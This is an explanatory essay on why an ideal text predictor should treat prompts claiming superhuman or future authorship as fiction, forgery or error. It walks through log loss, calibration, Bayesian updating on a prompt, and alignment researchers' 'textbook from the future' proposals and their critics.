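# Why a text predictor may treat claims of superhuman authorship as false

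## Text prediction and what a prompt tells the predictor

A large language model is a neural network that produces text. Developers usually train it first to predict the text of a very large collection of documents, and then to follow instructions and hold conversations. A model that has completed only the first stage continues whatever text a user gives it, which is called the prompt. The same model can produce very different continuations from different prompts.

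A user can write a prompt that presents the text as the work of a physicist or a novelist, and can just as easily present it as the work of a future genius or of an AI more capable than any person. In 2022 several people working on AI safety asked whether the continuation would then be as good as what that genius or AI would write. One argument holds that it would not, because a good predictor should treat the attribution (the statement of who wrote a text, when or where) as false. Assessing that argument takes some knowledge of what prediction training rewards and what information a prompt carries.

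### Log loss and calibration

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. To generate text, a program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats. During training, the model predicts each next token in existing documents. The log loss, also called cross-entropy loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Training adjusts the network to minimize the average of this loss.

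Suppose, with invented figures, that the words "The capital of Australia is" occur many times in the training documents. In 80 percent of cases the next word is "Canberra". In the other 20 percent the writer made a mistake and put "Sydney". Here is how three predictors score, using logarithms to base 2:

| Probability on "Canberra" | Probability on "Sydney" | Loss when "Canberra" comes next | Loss when "Sydney" comes next | Average loss |
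|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.32 | 2.32 | 0.72 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01 | 6.64 | 1.34 |

The predictor that matches the frequencies has the lowest average loss, and the confident one does worse than the one that splits its probability evenly. In general, if a word comes next with frequency $p$ and the predictor gives it probability $q$, the average loss is $-p\log q-(1-p)\log(1-q)$, which is lowest at $q=p$.

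The best predictor in the table puts 20 percent on a false statement. Log loss measures how well predictions fit what people wrote, including their errors, so a network that encodes the right answer could still lower its loss by predicting the wrong one. A model may therefore be able to write a correct answer but not write it after a given prompt. The blog Astral Codex Ten retells a story in which a user asked an early model a question and got a poor answer, then asked how a super-smart AI would answer it and got a good one. The network was the same both times, but the second prompt began a different kind of text.

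A predictor is calibrated when its probabilities match how often things turn out true. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard comparison with a weather forecaster, in which about 30 percent of the days given a 30 percent chance of rain should be wet. The paper also argues briefly that training on log loss pushes a model toward calibration. If the documents to which the model gives a probability above some threshold make up a different share of the training data than of the model's own output, multiplying all their probabilities by a common factor would lower the loss. The model would therefore not have reached even a local minimum.

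Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extend the idea from single tokens to the meaning of whole answers. If a model is right on only 60 percent of the questions where it is 70 percent confident, slightly lowering the probability of its top answers to those questions would reduce the loss. They prove that a model is calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this type would reduce the loss. The claim that training finds all the easy adjustments is an assumption with partial theoretical support.

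It also held up well in their more than 650 experiments, on models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. For each trivia or mathematics question, the researchers sampled 50 answers, grouped them by meaning, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Models trained only on prediction were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly, and small models did about as well as large ones. On the mathematics questions, the models became poorly calibrated when they reasoned step by step first. This fits the theory, which requires the network to encode how likely each answer is before producing its first word.

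Calibration is weaker than knowledge. A forecaster who gives the yearly average every morning is calibrated but nearly useless. Kalai and colleagues note that a model giving every document equal probability would also pass their minimal test. The theory also covers only questions like those in the training distribution, the population of texts that the training data came from.

### Base models and post-trained models

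A base model has been trained only to predict text. Post-training is any further training, which can use example conversations, human preferences between answers, or rewards for completing tasks. The chatbots most people use are post-trained.

How further training affects calibration depends on the method. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show good calibration before reinforcement learning (training by reward) and much poorer calibration after it. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one small model, Mistral-7B. The base version was fairly well calibrated, and so was a version trained further on example answers, a method that still uses log loss. A version also trained on preferences was badly calibrated. Across their experiments, post-trained models that were miscalibrated were typically overconfident, as one would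 expect from training that rewards right answers but not accurate probabilities.

It is less clear whether a post-trained model is still fundamentally a predictor. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that the prediction stage teaches a model to simulate many characters and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On that view, talking to a chatbot is like talking to a character in a story that the model is writing. In its summary of the work, the AI company Anthropic leaves open whether post-training also adds goals beyond producing plausible text. An argument about ideal text predictors therefore applies most directly to base models and needs extra support to be extended to chatbots.

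### Conditioning as inference about the source

The words that follow a prompt depend on things the prompt leaves out: who was writing, where, when and for what purpose. A good predictor has to take those into account. In probability theory, conditioning means updating a probability distribution on an observation, and an ideal predictor conditions on its prompt. Writing $s$ for a possible source of the text,

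$$P(\text{next}\mid\text{prompt})=\sum_s P(s\mid\text{prompt})\,P(\text{next}\mid s,\text{prompt}).$$

The predictor averages the possible sources' probabilities for what comes next, weighting each source by how probable it is given the prompt. This average gives the lowest expected loss, so training pushes a real network's output towards it, whether or not any part of the network computes it explicitly.

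Bayes' rule supplies the weights. Its most convenient form uses odds. For two hypotheses $A$ and $B$ and an observation $E$,

$$\frac{P(A\mid E)}{P(B\mid E)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\times\frac{P(E\mid A)}{P(E\mid B)}.$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observation is under one hypothesis than under the other. Suppose a collection of documents has one British author for every four Americans, and a British author is 32 times as likely as an American to use the spelling "colour" in a given passage. If "colour" appears there, the odds that the author is British are $\tfrac14\times 32=8$ to 1. If British authors would call a certain vehicle a "lorry" 90 percent of the time and Americans 1 percent, then seeing "colour" earlier in the text raises the probability that the next word is "lorry" from about 19 percent to about 80 percent, even though the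 two words are unrelated in meaning.

One bit of evidence doubles the odds. "Colour" provides five bits here because it multiplies the odds by 32, which is 2⁵. Bits from independent observations add up, and ten bits multiply the odds by about a thousand. An observation that is equally likely under both hypotheses provides no evidence, even if it sounds emphatic.

A model's predictions depend as much on its background information as on the prompt. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023), a study of how one might safely use strong predictors, gives the example of a prompt suggesting that Evan Hubinger has left the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about Hubinger might assign most of its probability to a move home to family. But Hubinger grew up in the Bay Area, so a model with that information might favour an earthquake as the explanation.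 Later events can also be evidence about earlier ones. If someone finds buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the treasure was very probably there yesterday.

A prompt could usually have come from several sources. Jermyn (2022), in *Conditioning Generative Models*, considers a text that opens with "I am Alice, the world's best alignment researcher". (AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend.) The writer might really be that researcher, a hostile AI playing along, or an overconfident human who sincerely believes the description.

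A text predictor weighs possible explanations of a prompt by their probability, regardless of what the prompt's writer wanted. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* (Jozdien, 2022) gives the example of a predictor conditioned on someone obtaining a lot of paperclips. The predictor will describe a person buying them in a shop. A machine that turns the planet into paperclips, the stock example of an AI pursuing a goal to absurd lengths, would satisfy the description more thoroughly, but it is a far less likely explanation.

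### Observations, not facts

A prompt can give the predictor evidence that certain words were observed, but it cannot make what they assert true. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with an example adapted from earlier work by Paul Christiano and others on a problem called eliciting latent knowledge. A model predicts what a security camera will show in a vault that holds a diamond. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a screen showing a picture of it in front of the lens, the camera image stays the same. Someone who sees only the predicted images can check whether the camera will show a diamond, but not whether the vault will contain one.

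Hubinger and colleagues argue that the whole process that produced a language model's training data acts as the model's camera on the world. People write about some events, truthfully or otherwise, and some of that writing ends up on the internet. A program collects pages, filters them, and cuts the result into tokens. The model's task is to predict those tokens, and to do that well it needs some representation of the world behind them. But a user can fix only the tokens, not the world itself. Hubinger and colleagues call this an observation conditional. A user can condition on a fact about the world only as far as some observation implies it.

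A prompt headed "Published in 2050" is evidence only that a document with that heading passed through the data-collection process. The prediction then depends on how likely each explanation for that document is, and the true date of writing remains a hidden variable. Even a date or web address that the builders of the training set attach as a separate label is still an observation that could be wrong.

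Hubinger and colleagues ran a small test with GPT-3.5, a post-trained OpenAI model from 2022. When they gave it the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that there is unfortunately no single solution, then gave generalities about what one would involve. That is a fair prediction of what a document with that title would have contained. When they presented the same title as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research organisation, the model wrote that the report contained a full solution. This showed that a few words of attribution can change what a model attempts. But they had asked only for an article that claims to solve the problem, and as they point out, they could not tell from the output whether it was the model's best attempt.

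### The request for a text from the future

Alignment researchers developed the idea of asking for much more than this in a handful of forum posts in mid-2022. Jermyn's post, a reply to a question from Hubinger, contains the most elaborate version. It describes a world that bans research into more capable AI in the year 2000, treats chips with more than 10,000 transistors as controlled substances, and spends 2 percent of its income on alignment. These arrangements hold for two thousand years. In the year 4000, researchers finish a textbook on how to align superhuman AI, with proofs, and others spend the next century checking it. The prompt ends with "The contents of the textbook are:", and the model is supposed to supply the rest.

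Jermyn called this a way to get a "Textbook from the Future" without the wait. He proposed sampling several textbooks from slightly different imagined histories, comparing them, and checking their proofs with independent software. The idea is attractive because a strong enough model of how research proceeds might predict where centuries of it would lead, even though present training data contain no solution to the alignment problem.

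Jermyn's imaginary model takes two inputs, the opening of a text and a list of "observations about the world", and he stipulates that it remains a good model of the world whatever appears on the list. He acknowledged that the scheme depends heavily on this stipulation. An ordinary language model has no separate input for facts. The ban on AI research and the two thousand years of stability would be sentences in its prompt, and their origin would be as open to question as the textbook's.

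In July 2022, Jozdien discussed the related plan of simulating a superhuman alignment researcher and credited it to janus, a pseudonymous writer who developed the view of language models as simulators. That September, janus mentioned the request for an alignment solution from 2,000 years in the future, but thought it more promising to have the model predict a process of inquiry step by step. A finished article presents its results in an order that suits readers, and a model with limited computing power would probably do badly if it had to work out an unsolved problem in that order.

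By January 2023, Hubinger and colleagues had simplified the request to conditioning the model on "what will be on the Alignment Forum in 2050". The Alignment Forum is one of the websites where this research appears. If the model worked out a plausible course of events between now and then, it could provide insights that would otherwise take decades to reach. They saw that it might instead respond with an article written today but labelled with a future date. Users would then get only what someone alive now could plausibly have written, even if the model could do better.

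## The argument, premise by premise

The suspicion that a future date in a prompt would only produce a present-day imitation predates the requests for textbooks from the future. People had been raising it since 2020 on LessWrong, a forum closely linked to the Alignment Forum, mostly in comments under someone else's more hopeful post. They usually gave the argument in a sentence or two. The full argument needs four premises, and each could be false for its own reasons.

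### Early statements

*Meta programming GPT*, a 2020 LessWrong post, asks how a future version of GPT, OpenAI's series of language models, would continue the words "I asked the superintelligence how to cure cancer. The superintelligence responded". (A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human.) The model might write what people imagine a superintelligence would say. It might instead work out what a real one would say, which would in effect require it to be superintelligent itself. The post concedes that the training data contain only human imitations of a superintelligence, but offers arithmetic as a reason for some hope. GPT-2 answered "what is 17+244?" with "11", which is wrong but is a number. Its successor had apparently learned how addition works, and could do sums it had never seen. The post suggests that a larger model might extrapolate to a superintelligence in the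 same way.

The first commenter to reply accepted the point about arithmetic but rejected the analogy. Continuing "24+51=" means guessing what comes next in a random internet text that contains that string. That is usually the right answer, and more reliably so if several correct sums come before it. The text about cancer, however, is "extremely unlikely to be generated by actual superintelligence", and the commenter would have bet against finding a real cure in the rest of it. The commenter added that a version of GPT at least as smart as them would reason the same way, and a less smart version could not cure cancer anyway.

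The commenter qualified this by noting that intelligence does not really lie on a single scale, so a model could in principle be very good at biology and poor at judging where a text came from. But it takes very little skill to notice that nobody in 2020 had a superintelligence to interview, so the dilemma still holds fairly well.

Two more readers responded to the proposals of 2022. One, commenting on janus's essay on language models as simulators, imagined asking a very capable model to explain, as a hostile superintelligence, how to take over the world. The reader expected the model to write what a human playing that part would write, even if it could in theory produce the real plan, and expected the same gap between ability and output to limit its usefulness for alignment research. The other doubted that prompting would ever yield a textbook from the future, and searched LessWrong for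 essays that claimed to come from the future. The first result was a writing game called "Wikipedia Articles from the Future". The training data already includes writing by people pretending to be from the future, so the most likely continuation of such a prompt is more pretend writing.

That commenter had been impressed by Minerva, a Google model that did unexpectedly well at mathematics, but attributed its success to training data full of the kind of reasoning its users wanted. There is no comparable collection, billions of words long, of people solving problems closely related to alignment.

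The most detailed version of the argument is in the discussion under Oleg Trott's post *Alignment*. Trott proposed prompting a very good language model to do whatever a chosen person, after careful thought, would have wanted it to do. A commenter objected that a base model would instead write whatever tends to follow such a prompt on the internet. Suppose a web page begins "Notes From a Prompt Factory". Prompt factories do not exist, so the rest of the page is fiction. A more capable model is more likely to recognise this, and so more likely to write fiction.

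Someone answered that this description was technically true but uncharitable, since one could also call humans clumps of molecules that follow physical laws. The commenter replied that a full physical simulation of a person picking an apple would show a person picking an apple, so the descriptions in terms of molecules and goals agree about what happens. But a prediction of what follows "Notes From a Prompt Factory" on today's internet would not be notes from a prompt factory.

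The commenter also denied that the objection makes everything a language model writes untrustworthy. The proof that there are infinitely many primes appears in many places, and people rarely fake it, so a model should usually get it right. But nobody knew how to build a working fusion power plant, so any blueprints for one on the internet were fictional or wrong. If a base model nevertheless produces working blueprints from a prompt alone, that "actually reflects suboptimal next-text prediction on its part".

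### The four premises and how each could fail

Call the hypothesis that a claim of authorship is true the genuine reading, and the hypotheses on which it is untrue, chiefly fiction, forgery and error, the false readings. A superhuman author is one able to write something that no human author in the training data could have written. The argument then runs:

1. Given a prompt, the predictor writes what would follow it in the training distribution.
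2. In that distribution, claims of superhuman authorship are almost never true.
3. Such a claim is cheap to write, so it hardly favours the genuine reading.
4. On the false readings the writer is human, so the text is at best what a human could write.

If all four hold, a prompt that merely announces a superhuman author gets a human imitation of one.

The premise about the training distribution describes an ideal. Most prompts never occurred in the training data, so "what would follow" means how the text would probably continue if it appeared in one more document from the same collection. The data do not fully determine the answer. Two networks with the same training loss can predict different continuations of an unfamiliar prompt, and which network a developer gets depends on details of the architecture and the training method.

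The premise would be false of a network that had learned a cruder rule, such as "match the quality described in the introduction". That rule would predict most training documents well, because most people who introduce a text as a physicist's are telling the truth. *Meta programming GPT* in effect hoped that some such rule would extend past the best human writing, as addition had extended to new sums. Experiments are needed to show whether real networks infer their sources or follow cruder rules, and post-training can deliberately make the premise false.

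The premise that claims of superhuman authorship are almost never true holds for any collection of texts made before superhuman authors existed. The predictor should still give such a claim a probability above zero. Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating a chance from a tally, gives a probability of $1/(n+2)$ that the next claim will be true after $n$ false ones and no true ones. A predictor using only a tally of ten thousand false claims would put the chance at about one in ten thousand. Background knowledge makes the chance much lower, because a text from the year 4000 would need time travel to get into the collection, and a superintelligence at work in 2020 would have left other traces.

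The premise depends on the share of claims of superhuman authorship that are true. A few genuine documents would make little difference among millions of stories. The premise would fail once a substantial share of the texts that claim superhuman authorship really had it, or once the predictor had good evidence that they did.

A claim of superhuman authorship is easy to make, but its strength as evidence depends on the alternatives. Suppose, with invented figures, that a superhuman author would announce itself in half of its documents, and that humans write such an announcement in one document out of 100,000. The announcement is then 50,000 times as likely from a superhuman author as from a human picked at random, which is almost 16 bits of evidence. But it raises the probability of a novelist or a hoaxer by even more, since people writing that sort of text include the announcement nearly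 every time. The announcement therefore shows that the document is not a recipe or a football report, but it doesn't favor a superhuman author over a human imitating one.

Some people have tried to improve on the bare announcement. One critic of the argument jokingly suggested a prompt reporting that Google had released a very advanced AI aligned with human values, followed by a question and the words "it says". *Meta programming GPT* suggests replacing the word "superintelligence", which has associations from science fiction, with an invented robot called RQRST that devises accurate scientific theories, or with Robert Riley, the finest geneticist of the 21st century. These changes may affect which imitators are likely, but an imitator could write the new claims as easily as the original, and stories often begin by introducing an unfamiliar character with sweeping powers. For the premise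 to fail, the prompt would need to contain something that imitators could not easily produce.

The last premise assumes that a person makes the false claim. An AI could also put a false name or date on its work, and if that AI were superhuman, its text might be too. This possibility hardly matters as long as the training distribution contains no such authors.

The output can also fall far short of the "at best" in that premise. A novelist who needs a superintelligence to explain its cure for cancer writes a few confident sentences and moves on, rather than supplying the best biology that any human could write. *Meta programming GPT* warned of this kind of output, such as a vague suggestion about combining genetic engineering with medicines made from fungi. Its more promising prompt imitates an ordinary laboratory report in which a team describes destroying cancer cells by using a virus to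 deliver a gene-editing system. The text breaks off just as it begins to list the genes. The most likely author of that prompt is a working geneticist, and a model that predicts a working geneticist will probably write better biology than one that predicts a novelist. A claim of superhuman authorship can thus make the output worse than a modest claim would.

This is compatible with the story about the early model that gave a better answer when a user asked how a super-smart AI would reply, because people already knew the answer to that user's question. A writer who knows the answer to a question can have a brilliant character answer it correctly. Attributing a text to a genius can therefore raise its quality, but only up to the level of what people who write about geniuses know.

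### A worked example

Consider only documents that already announce a superhuman author, and suppose that the odds in favour of the genuine reading among them are one to a billion. The rest of the prompt gives a date, the name of a laboratory and a table of contents. Suppose generously that these details are ten times as likely if the document is genuine. Then

$$\frac{P(\text{genuine}\mid\text{prompt})}{P(\text{false}\mid\text{prompt})}=\frac{1}{10^{9}}\times 10=\frac{1}{10^{8}}.$$

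The genuine reading now has a probability of about one in a hundred million. Evidence would have to multiply the prior odds by a billion to make them even. That takes about 30 bits, since 2³⁰ is slightly more than a billion, and the details in this prompt supplied 3.3.

The billion is an invented figure, and a reader might reasonably start somewhere else:

| Prior odds for the genuine reading | Odds after a prompt ten times likelier if genuine | Bits needed from the prior for even odds |
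|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 1 to 100 | 10.0 |
| 1 to 10,000 | 1 to 1,000 | 13.3 |
| 1 to 1 million | 1 to 100,000 | 19.9 |
| 1 to 1 billion | 1 to 100 million | 29.9 |

Even in the top row, the imitators are a hundred times as probable as the genuine author. The conclusion depends far more on how little evidence the prompt provides than on the exact prior.

Thirty details, each twice as likely in a genuine document as in a hoax, would provide 30 bits of evidence if they were independent. But a hoaxer who invents a plausible laboratory will also invent plausible colleagues and a plausible funding body. Once the first few details have shown that any imitator must be careful, further details are about as likely in a hoax as in a genuine document and add almost no evidence.

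If an ideal predictor gives the claim of superhuman authorship a one in a hundred million chance of being true, as in the figures above, then about one in a hundred million of its samples will be a genuine superhuman author's text. The user would still have to recognise that sample. Checking software might do this for a proof, but recognising it would be much harder if it were advice on how to govern the world.

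People often try to make output more reliable by lowering the temperature, which makes the program favour the most probable tokens even more strongly than the model does. This helps with the infinitude of primes, as the commenter under Trott's post noted, because most texts on the subject are right and the occasional joke or mistake drops out. With a claim of superhuman authorship, it works against the user, because the genuine text is the rare case that drops out.

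### The update during generation

The predictor also updates its estimate of the author as it writes. Nothing in the basic set-up marks where the prompt ended, so the predictor treats its own earlier words the same way as the user's. Anything it writes that fits one kind of author better than another therefore shifts the estimate toward that kind.

Suppose that a much better prompt has brought the genuine reading up to 1 percent, or odds of 1 to 99. The program then draws a first sentence that an imitator would be 20 times as likely to write, perhaps a grand remark about the destiny of mankind where a real textbook would begin with a definition. The odds become

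$$\frac{1}{99}\times\frac{1}{20}=\frac{1}{1980},$$

which is a probability of about 0.05 percent. A second sentence with the same ratio brings it down to about 0.0025 percent. By the end of the first paragraph the predictor is, for practical purposes, writing science fiction.

Text that an ideal predictor generates can count for or against the genuine reading. Suppose imitators begin with a grand remark 80 percent of the time and genuine authors 4 percent of the time, which gives the ratio of 20. The program will then draw a grand remark in about 79 percent of runs, and the probability of the genuine reading will fall to 0.05 percent. In the other 21 percent, it will draw a plain definition, and the probability will rise to about 4.6 percent. The average, weighted by how often each happens, is still exactly 1 percent.

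So the update settles which kind of author a given text will have without changing the long-run proportions. If the probability of a real superhuman author starts at 1 percent and later sentences keep separating the two kinds of author, about 99 runs in a hundred end up as clear imitations and one ends up as the real thing. A patient user with a good way of checking could then draw a few hundred samples to find a real one. If the probability were one in a hundred million, this would take far too many samples, and a single long sample can't recover once its opening has gone the wrong way.

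A real network may also be unable to write convincingly as the author it has started to predict. Its mistakes then count as evidence against that author, and the average does fall. *Janus' GPT Wrangling*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, describes something similar in stories janus generated with GPT-3. In one Victorian story, a character took out a mobile phone. The model had to continue the text as if a human had written it, which required a reason for a human to have included the phone. According to janus, such mistakes were the most common trigger for stories in which the characters gradually realise that some sort of fiction engine is writing them.

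janus has also reported that GPT-3, when its text begins to loop, sometimes continues as though GPT-2 had written it. Repetition was a well-known weakness of the older model, so this is a sensible inference about the source. These are one experienced user's observations, made with prompts chosen to get interesting results. They show that a model's own errors can change what kind of document it takes itself to be continuing, but give no idea how often.

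An error can do damage even if it doesn't change who the author appears to be. In a later debate about GPT, a commenter described asking ChatGPT for commentary on a chess game. At some point it would write that the queen had been captured when it had not, and from then on the commentary relied on that mistake. Given a textbook from the future with a false lemma on its second page, the predictor might treat the lemma as evidence of a careless author, or it might use the lemma to prove further results.

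### Ability and output

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, argues that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it, which looks like a direct reply to the argument so far. He is answering the common claim that a system trained on human text can become no more capable than the humans who wrote it. Somewhere on the internet there may be a table in which each row gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes. The person who made the table only had to multiply, but a model reading from left to right gets the product first and has to factor it to predict the rest. For large primes, no known practical method can do this on ordinary computers.

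More ordinary texts are also harder to predict than to write. The results section of a scientific paper records what happened in an experiment, and its author could read the figures off an instrument. A news story reports events that perhaps nobody was clever enough to foresee. People also spend days polishing text that a model must predict in a single pass. Even human mistakes make prediction harder. Yudkowsky compares a good predictor to an actress who knows someone so well that she can guess which errors they will make. She makes those errors when she plays that person, but she may not be equally prone to them herself.

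Some readers doubted that networks of any realistic size could get that good. Others objected that the best possible score on a task shows little about what a trained system will actually do. Yudkowsky replied that he meant only to refute the idea that imitating humans limits a system to human-level ability, which was a narrower claim than many critics had assumed. He is right about that, because training on human text continues to reward better inference after a model has surpassed the people who wrote the text.

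But this conclusion is about what a model may be able to do, while the four premises are about what it will write after a particular prompt. The actress shows how the two are compatible. She may be far cleverer than her character, and that cleverness lets her perform the character's mistakes accurately. If the part is a novelist pretending to be a superintelligence, a superhuman actress will portray the novelist's pretence with superhuman accuracy.

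In the formula for an ideal predictor, extra ability can improve both the estimate of who wrote the prompt and the prediction of what that writer would put next. These improvements bring the continuation closer to what the likely author would have written, but they don't make that author cleverer.

Suppose a predictor could factor 300-digit numbers. If its prompt contained the first forty rows of an accurate table of products and their prime factors, followed by a new product, it would write the correct factors. If the same number appeared in a forum post by someone who boasts of factoring such numbers mentally but has never been right, the best prediction would be a pair of wrong numbers of the kind the boaster would choose. The predictor has the same abilities in both cases, but only the first prompt leads it to show them.

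The same thing happens at the edges of human knowledge. In the training data, human authors who write "the cause of this disease is" in a textbook mostly continue with "unknown". A model that had worked out the cause from the rest of medicine would still get a lower loss by predicting "unknown" than by giving the cause. One commenter proposed editing the data, for example by replacing every statement that science does not yet know something with a note that the topic belongs in a more advanced textbook, so that the model would at least not learn the limits of human knowledge from those passages.

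The table of primes also shows that the premise that a human imitator's text is at best what a human could write is ambiguous. A human could write the factors in the table, having chosen the primes first, but could not work them out from the product. A predictor can therefore produce a superhuman answer while predicting a human author, provided that the author had an easier way to get the answer. An experimenter has an easier way, as does a journalist writing after the event, but a novelist describing the inventions of the year 4000 does not.

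The argument therefore gives reason to think only that announcing a superhuman author is a poor way to bring out superhuman ability in a base model, not that the model could never reveal it. The 2020 reply had already suggested that a realistic opening of an academic paper about a new cure for cancer would be more likely to lead to an actual cure. Researchers do sometimes find treatments in the laboratory that nobody could have deduced in advance, but most papers that announce a cure for cancer overstate their case, and a good predictor would take that into account too.

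Training may only weakly discourage the mistake that would give users what they want. The commenter on fusion blueprints was right that a base model producing working ones from such a prompt would be predicting badly, but it need not be predicting very badly. Suppose a credulous model assigns a 50% probability to the claim being genuine whenever a document claims a superhuman author, and is otherwise ideal. When the document turns out to be a story, the model has still given it at least half the probability that a perfect predictor would have. Its loss on the entire document is therefore at most about one bit higher, while the total loss on a text of a few pages is typically thousands of bits. If one document in a million makes such a claim, the average increase is at most about a millionth of a bit per document.

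A model that believed claims of superhuman authorship would make only a small error, and training on the documents that contain those claims could hardly correct it alone. But telling sources apart improves prediction on almost all other text. A model that cannot distinguish news from satire, research from crank science, or sincere reviews from paid ones predicts much worse. A network that has learned these distinctions would need some special reason to stop making them when an author claims to be a superintelligence.

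## Fiction, forgery, error and other readings

A predictor that assigns very low probability to a claim of superhuman authorship still has to predict the next word, and the best prediction depends on why the claim is untrue. For example, a novelist and a swindler could write the same first page of a book supposedly from the future but continue it very differently.

### What the writer knows and intends

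The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's first attempt at a definition describes fiction as writing that misrepresents the world, though not in order to deceive. *Fictions that don't tell the truth* discusses how lying differs from fiction, using the example of Jorge Luis Borges's story "The Lottery in Babylon", whose narrator begins by saying that he has been a proconsul and a slave. Borges knew he had been neither, but he was not lying. On one traditional account, a liar must also intend the reader to believe the falsehood.

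A false attribution can be fiction, forgery or error. In fiction, the writer knows the attribution is untrue and expects readers to know it too, whereas a forger wants readers to believe it. In an error, a real text carries the wrong name or date, perhaps without anyone meaning to mislead. Some anonymous Latin poems, for example, were attributed to Ovid. Such errors tend to favour famous people, because people often credit a quotation to someone better known than its author.

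Another possibility is honest overclaiming, in which the author sincerely believes in a solution that does not work. The name and date may be correct, but the claim about what the author can do is wrong. For example, Gene Ray appears to have been sincere when he argued on Time Cube, a website he launched in 1997, that each day is really four days happening at once, and described himself as the "wisest man on earth".

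Readers cannot always tell from a text what its writer intended. In 2000 and 2001, someone on internet forums claimed to be an American soldier from the year 2036, and eventually took the name John Titor. In 2018 an artist who said he had advised the people responsible called the posts a literary experiment. Their makers may have thought of them as fiction, while many readers treated them as a true report or a hoax. A predictor only has to predict what the writer would post next, which it can do without settling what to call the posts.

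### A physics textbook dated 2150

Suppose a prompt consists of the title page of a physics textbook, the date 2150, and the heading "Chapter 1: Gravity and quantum theory". Physicists today have no tested theory that combines the two. A reader looking for future physics would hope the chapter contains one.

If the page belongs to a novel, the novelist needs only a few impressive sentences from the chapter about the great unification of the 2090s before the story moves on. *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, an essay on strange behaviour in language models, considers a similar case, in which a prompt says that Jane has an IQ of 9000 and a computer of unlimited power. A truthful narrator would be unlikely to write that, so the model should expect fiction. Clever people in bad fiction are what the essay calls "Hollywood-smart". They invent gadgets and talk in jargon but make stupid mistakes whenever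 the plot needs them. The story may well credit Jane with inventing a gadget, but it is unlikely to include a correct blueprint.

The essay concludes that Jane should answer questions less accurately than Alice, whom another prompt describes only as a smart, honest assistant with an online encyclopaedia. It bases this on reasoning about the training data and offers no measurements. The mechanism is plausible, though, and implies that the 2150 novelist will name a unified theory without stating one.

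A forger has to keep up the pretence for longer. Research on lying suggests that a forger would leave out details that can be checked. *Verbal Lie Detection*, a review of the field, explains that a detailed story makes a liar in an interview more convincing, but an investigator may check the details. Liars can reduce that risk by giving plenty of details that nobody can check. In a meta-analysis of 14 studies, liars gave fewer checkable details than truth tellers, with a standardised difference of 0.42. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen truth teller would give more checkable details than a randomly chosen liar about 62 percent of the time. When interviewers asked for details they could check, the difference rose to 0.80, or about 71 percent of the time.

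Liars do not seem to make up for this by adding uncheckable details. *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* describes a meta-analysis of 28 comparisons in which liars gave no more of these details than truth tellers did. These studies tested people giving accounts of events, so they are only indirect evidence about textbooks. But a forger who fears checking has the same motive to avoid checkable details. The forged chapter might contain about as much history of imaginary physicists as a real one would of real physicists, but leave out the mass of any new particle that an existing laboratory could look for.

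Some forgers take more risks. Titor predicted that an American civil war would begin in 2004, which anyone could later check. But he also said that his journey had created a new timeline where events might differ, so a failed prediction would not disprove his story. He also described a little-known capability of an old IBM computer, and engineers who had worked on the machine confirmed it. A forgery can therefore include accurate and surprising facts, but only ones that someone already knew when the forger was writing.

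Of the readings in which the claimed date is false, an error probably gives the best physics. Perhaps a cataloguer typed 2150 instead of 2015. The predictor would then write what competent physicists wrote in 2015, which is that general relativity and quantum theory each work very well but nobody has a tested way to combine them. A student could learn a lot from this chapter, but it would contain no physics that was unknown in 2015.

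An honest overclaimer would try to answer the question. One example would be a retired engineer who has spent twenty years on a theory of everything and dates his book 2150 because he is sure schools will be teaching it by then. The chapter would have definitions, equations and derivations. Unlike the forger, the engineer has no reason to avoid testable claims, since he expects them to pass, and this makes some of his mistakes easy to find. Others could take an expert weeks to find because he has worked hard on the theory, though he has hidden nothing on purpose. The chapter might also contain a good idea, which is less likely in a novelist's prop.

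All these continuations could open with equally confident sentences about gravity, so a user could not tell from the tone which kind of author the predictor is simulating.

### Prompts and the model's own output

Hubinger and colleagues add two readings that are possible only because language models exist. One is that the text is a prompt. A page that claims to come from 2150 and stops just where the valuable part should begin looks a lot like something a person would type into a model. The training data probably include examples of such prompts, along with what the models wrote in response.

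A predictor that treats the page as a prompt may continue with more prompt. After the chapter heading it might write "Use the style of a graduate textbook, include worked examples, and do not say that the answer is unknown." If the page seems to come from a database of prompts, the predictor might write the next prompt, which could be an unrelated request for a cake recipe. If the database also records answers, it might write the answer that an earlier model gave. Depending on that model, the answer could be a fair summary of present-day physics or science fiction.

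This reading becomes more likely as the supposed document becomes less likely. Real events limit what a newspaper or a physics department will publish, but someone writing a prompt can type anything. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that users can reliably disguise a prompt from a capable model. They are more hopeful about a model that recognises a prompt and still predicts what would follow if the page really appeared in its data. They consider this plausible but uncertain, because it depends on which of two rules the network learns, and both fit the training data. They also note that developers have commercial reasons to solve the problem, since a model that only extends its prompts is of little use.

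The other reading is that the model itself wrote the text. Predictions are usually judged by how well they match how often each word really comes next. But if the model is the author, each word comes next exactly as often as the model predicts, whatever it predicts. A model that expects itself to write "banana" next, and therefore writes "banana", has predicted correctly. Almost any second page of the textbook would be a valid prediction, so this reading doesn't ensure that the page will contain physics.

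After a few pages, most of the text in front of a model is its own writing, even if the user didn't intend it. This is harmless if the model can't tell its own writing apart from real text, but Hubinger and colleagues expect that recognising its own writing will generally be easier for a model than producing text indistinguishable from real text. Their reason is that some features of the world, such as the prime factors of a large number, are easier to check than to produce.

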